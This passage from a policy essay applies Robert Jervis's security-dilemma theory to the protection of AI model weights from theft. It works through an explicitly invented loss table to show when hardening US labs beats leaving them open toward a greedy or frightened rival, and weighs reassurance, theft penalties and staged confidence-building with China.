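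Protecting cities is usually unthreatening, but it threatens a rival when each side's safety depends on being able to retaliate, as it does with nuclear weapons. This is why some arms controllers opposed missile defences for cities but accepted them for missile fields. Under MAIM, the proposed regime of mutual sabotage, defences against sabotage would alarm a rival in the same way, but defences against copying would not.

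Concealment also affects how a lab looks from abroad. Jervis observed that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and he finds this principle behind the common bans on carrying concealed weapons. Guarding weights only protects them from theft, but if a lab hides its strongest model, a rival may see that model as an offensive weapon.

Jervis described four possible worlds, depending on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and whether defence looks different from offence. He had armies and missiles in mind, but theft from AI labs fits his scheme fairly well. At present the best attackers have the advantage over most labs, and security measures are easy to tell from tools for theft. In that world states can protect themselves without alarming each other, but aggression is still possible and may be easy. If the labs became very hard to rob, they would move into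 the world he calls doubly stable, where attackers have little to gain and their preparations reveal their intentions.

The AI models themselves are much harder to classify as offensive or defensive. A system that finds software flaws can help repair software or attack it, so a rival cannot tell from the system alone what its owner intends. Security measures do not remove this ambiguity, but they do not add to it.

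Better security at AI labs may be harmless and still leave a frightened rival as frightened as before. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that when defence has the advantage, every kind of state adopts defences, so a defensive posture is little evidence of a state's motives. An American government bent on domination would guard its models at least as carefully as a peaceful one. Montgomery concludes that a state in this position has to make large concessions to show that it means well, and that it can do so without endangering itself only when neither attack nor defence has an advantage.

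### How sure a government has to be

Washington could treat the choice as a bet on what kind of rival it faces. The losses in the table are invented, and a higher number is worse. The security measures bring a loss of 2, from the money spent and slower research. If the rival is frightened, they also alarm it, which adds 2, or 6 if the labs also stop disclosing what their models can do. Leaving the labs open brings a loss of 10 if the rival is an opportunist, meaning a greedy state that feels safe, because it keeps stealing and grows stronger. The loss is 1 if the rival is frightened, because it takes only enough to feel secure.

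| Policy | Opportunist | Frightened state | State that is both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the labs open | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Harden them and stay open about capabilities | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Harden them and go silent | 2 | 8 | 8 |

Suppose the rival is one of the first two types, and g is the chance that it is an opportunist. The average loss from hardening the labs is 2g + 4(1 − g), or 4 − 2g. The average loss from leaving them open is 10g + (1 − g), or 1 + 9g. Hardening is better when g is above 3/11, about 27 per cent. If hardening comes with silence, its average loss rises to 8 − 6g, and it is better only when g is above 7/15, about 47 per cent.

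The first figure is well below half because leaving the labs open to an opportunist loses 8 more than hardening would, while hardening against a frightened state loses only 3 more than leaving them open. A government that sees a 35 per cent chance that its rival is an opportunist should therefore harden the labs, but it should leave them open if the only alternative is hardening them in silence. If the rival is both greedy and frightened, leaving the labs open is the worst choice, so the government should harden them, but doing so in silence doubles the loss from hardening.

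The results depend on the numbers assumed. Openness seems to do little harm against a frightened state only because the loss from that state's thefts is set at 1. But a frightened state might rush a stolen model into use without testing it, or have it stolen in turn. If the loss were 5, hardening with openness about capabilities would be better whatever the chance of an opportunist, and hardening in silence would be better only if that chance were above 27 per cent.

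People who fear spirals would dispute a different number, the average loss from hardening against a frightened state. They worry about rare disasters, such as a rival bombing a data centre or recklessly launching its own model because it thinks it is about to lose. If that possibility raised the average loss from 4 to 40, Washington would need to be about 83 per cent sure it faced an opportunist before hardening. So the two camps can agree on how likely it is that the rival is frightened and still disagree about hardening, because they differ on how dangerous a frightened rival is. Jervis's distinction between defence and offence is relevant here, because a sudden military takeover of the labs might bring a state close to war, while it is hard to see why a limit on outgoing data would.

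Estimating g is harder than using it. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the European settlement. The military departments mostly disagreed, and he thought they lacked insight. Vansittart was right, but Jervis doubts that he had better evidence or reasoning than the people who were wrong. One correct guess cannot show that a method works, and officials who are sure about China today may be confident because of temperament. A threshold of 27 per cent is therefore useful, since a government can pass it without being certain.

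### Firmness and reassurance together

Jervis prefers policies that can survive a wrong guess about intentions, and Glaser is concerned with rivals that are both greedy and frightened. Both lines of reasoning lead to a mixture of firmness and reassurance. In the example, suppose that reassurance adds a loss of 0.5 and removes three quarters of the alarm that hardening causes. Hardening with reassurance would then have a total loss of 2.5 against an opportunist and 3 against a frightened state, so reassurance would be worth adding unless Washington was more than two thirds sure that it faced an opportunist. If the rival was both greedy and frightened, reassurance would always be worth adding.

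Penalties can both deter and reassure a rival state if they depend on theft. Connally's comparison with a burglary law suits a declared penalty for stealing models fairly well, though it was a poor defence of a military alliance. A state that doesn't steal has nothing to fear from such a penalty, whereas a broad restriction on chips makes it easier for Chinese officials to believe that the United States wants to keep China down whatever China does. But an accused burglar gets a trial before an independent court, while Washington would be the victim, the judge and the police. Beijing would therefore want to see some evidence and a clear way for a penalised company to clear its name.

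The United States could also help its rivals protect their own models. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American defence analysts argued that both superpowers would be safer if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles, because a government that does not fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack has less reason to strike first. American labs might similarly publish their methods for guarding weights for Chinese labs to use. That would lower the chance of a powerful Chinese model reaching terrorists or North Korea, and show that Washington did not depend on being able to steal from its competitors. American intelligence agencies would dislike this policy, and Jervis notes the general objection that a rival may take advantage of its new safety to commit hostile acts.

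Small steps limit the damage if reassurance fails. Jervis recommends dividing a large exchange into small ones, so that each side can check whether the other has kept its word before risking more. Washington might begin by sharing the results of safety tests on a single model, in return for the same from a Chinese lab, before either side considered inspections. It would also need to avoid sounding desperate for a deal. Jervis warns that if one side seems to have no choice but to cooperate, the other can threaten to walk away unless it gets more.

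The order of security and openness also matters. Glaser thinks that restraint alone would be too risky with a state that is both greedy and frightened, because its greedy side may see restraint as an opening. Labs with badly guarded weights can offer little openness, since describing a powerful model helps thieves choose what to steal. Once the weights are hard to copy, a lab can say much more about what its models can do, and let outsiders test them, with less fear of helping someone steal them.
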